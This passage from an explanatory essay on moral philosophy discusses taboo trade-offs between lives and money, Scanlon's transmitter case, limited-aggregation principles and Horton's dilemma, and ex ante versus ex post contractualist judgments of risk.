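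Participants were outraged when Robert kept the money. They also thought less of him for saving Johnny after long deliberation than for saving him at once. When he had to choose between two children, they thought more of him if he deliberated for a long time. Tetlock and colleagues also found signs of "moral cleansing", in which people who have contemplated a forbidden trade try to reaffirm their values. Each version was tested on a small group of fewer than 30 people.

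The results fit Raz's account less well than they first seem to. If participants had thought Johnny's life and $1 million incomparable, they should have found either choice reasonable. Instead, they condemned one choice and disliked any hesitation before making the other. These reactions look more like lexical priority for the life. They also fit Hanselmann and Tanner's argument in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that moral values can make a decision easier when people refuse to trade them.

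However, the refusal may not last. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with such a trade once someone presents it as routine or as a tragic choice. Robert might say, for example, that the $1 million would save other children. Saying this could hide the trade, or it could give participants information they needed, since hospitals do save lives with their money.

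The experiments can't show whether lives and money can be measured on a common scale. People may be outraged because they soundly believe that some goods should not be traded for money, or because they have never had to divide a hospital's budget. The findings help explain why officials who use a price for a life may prefer not to discuss it.

### The technician and the football match

A weighted sum compares different effects and also adds them up across people. At the US transport department's prices, saving one second for each of 2.3 billion people therefore outweighs one death.

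The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of addition, using a case quoted in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, rescuers must switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, interrupting a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match has an hour to run, and waiting until it ends would not make his injury worse. Scanlon thinks they should rescue Jones now, however many people are watching.

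Scanlon's reason is that we should be able to justify our actions to each person they affect, so he compares people's complaints one at a time. A viewer who misses fifteen minutes of football has a much weaker complaint than a man who must endure another hour of shocks. The viewers can't combine their complaints, because nobody suffers the total. This approach is a form of contractualism, which asks what principles people could justify to one another. Scanlon has since become less sure of it. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he lists developing this idea into a specific moral theory among contributions that "may well have been mistakes".

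If we only compare one person with one other, we must save one person from death rather than a thousand from paralysis, which few people accept. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart discusses views between this extreme and adding up every claim, which add up some claims and ignore others. Frances Kamm, for instance, considers a choice between saving one person's life and saving another's while also curing a third person's sore throat. A defender of limited addition would toss a coin, because a sore throat shouldn't decide who lives.

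Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a principle that he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. *On Limited Aggregation* sets it out in steps, which come to this:

- Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help, and claims compete if we can't satisfy them all.
- A claim is stronger if help would do the person more good, or if she would be worse off without it.
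- A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
- We should add up the claims that count and choose the option with the greatest sum.

On this principle, enough people facing being bedridden for life can outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people facing very minor harms can. Mann (2026) defends a view of this kind and says the same about mild headaches.

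Voorhoeve decides whether a lesser claim counts against a greater one by asking whether the person with the lesser claim may put herself first. According to Hart, Voorhoeve holds that nobody may save her own finger rather than a stranger's life, so a finger doesn't count against a life. Someone facing paralysis may perhaps save herself first, and if so, her claim does count. The test is intuitive, but people will draw the line in different places, and a slightly worse injury can change a claim from not counting at all to counting in full.

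### Small steps and larger groups

One objection to limited addition uses a chain of harms that runs from death through paralysis, a lost leg, a lost finger and a broken finger to a headache. Suppose that 50 people with each later harm outweigh one person with the harm before it. After five steps, 312.5 million headaches outweigh one death, a conclusion that full addition implies but limited addition was meant to avoid.

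Voorhoeve's principle blocks the conclusion, because a headache may count against a broken finger and still not count against a death. But it also creates a cycle, in which each group in the chain outweighs the one before it and the first outweighs the last. No utility function can represent such a cycle. A rescue team that could help any one of the groups could still decide, because the death would exclude the headaches from consideration. But adding or removing one group could then change the order of two others, as closing a road did when the planner had a tolerance for risk.

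Joe Horton has a related objection about what happens when groups grow. Suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, a claim to keep a leg has a strength of 30, and a claim to keep a finger has a strength of 8. Suppose also that a claim counts only if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest claim on the other side.

| | Group X | Group Y | Group to help |
|---|---|---|---|
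| At first | One leg: 30 | Five fingers: 40 | Y |
| After others join | One leg and a life at 98: 128 | Six fingers and a life at 100: only the life counts, so 100 | X |

Y has gone from winning to losing, even though it gained more claims than X and its new life-or-death claim is slightly stronger. Because a person's life is at risk in X, the finger claims in Y no longer count. Adding up all the claims would have favoured Y both times, by 40 to 30 and then by 148 to 128.

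Horton argues that views which avoid this result face a different one. On these views, two groups that would each lose on their own can win if they merge, even though the two groups that beat them also merge. He calls the choice between these results a "fatal dilemma". Hart denies that it is fatal, but full addition has the advantage of producing neither result.

### Before the event or after it

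Every day people accept small risks of death for convenience. A father who drives out for ice cream has a tiny chance of killing someone on the way, and over millions of such trips somebody will die. Broadcasting football on television also eventually leads to the deaths of a few electricians. If no amount of minor pleasure can outweigh a death, it seems that the father should stay at home and television stations should stop broadcasting football.

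Many contractualists answer that we should judge a risk beforehand, or ex ante, by what each person can expect from it. Suppose a road scheme saves 100 million people four minutes each and exposes each of them to a 1 in 10 million risk of death. At the US prices, everyone gets $1.45 of time and bears $1.37 of risk, so nobody has reason to object. Afterwards, about ten people are dead and the others have each saved four minutes. If we judge the scheme at that point, or ex post, by comparing the strongest claims, it is indefensible, because we are weighing four minutes against an actual death instead of a small risk of one.

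Comparing each person's claim before the outcome is known can give a different answer from adding up expected costs. With two passengers in the car, adding up the dollar values favoured the fast road. If we compare claims one at a time, the pedestrian's $1.37 of risk outweighs either passenger's $1.09 of time, so the car should take the slow road however many passengers it carries. But if 100 pedestrians shared the same total risk, each would bear little more than a cent of it, and the same method would favour the fast road, even though the expected number of deaths would be unchanged.

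*On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that judging risks beforehand has consequences that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends judging them afterwards. For example, we might have to choose between treating one child who will otherwise certainly die and vaccinating a million people who each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Judged beforehand, the child's claim is far stronger than anyone else's, so we should treat the child and expect ten other people to die. Judged afterwards, ten people have claims as strong as the child's, which favours the vaccine.

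Yet if we judge only by the deaths that follow, the objection about the father and his ice cream applies again. Adding up the risks avoids both problems, but it means combining small claims, which contractualists want to avoid. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) examines whether they have any real alternative to addition.

Judging the scheme beforehand also makes the verdict depend on what people know. Suppose everyone knew in advance which ten people the road scheme would kill. Each of the ten could then object to certain death, and a saving of four minutes' travel time could not answer that objection. Without that knowledge, the same ten people would die, but nobody would have had grounds to object.
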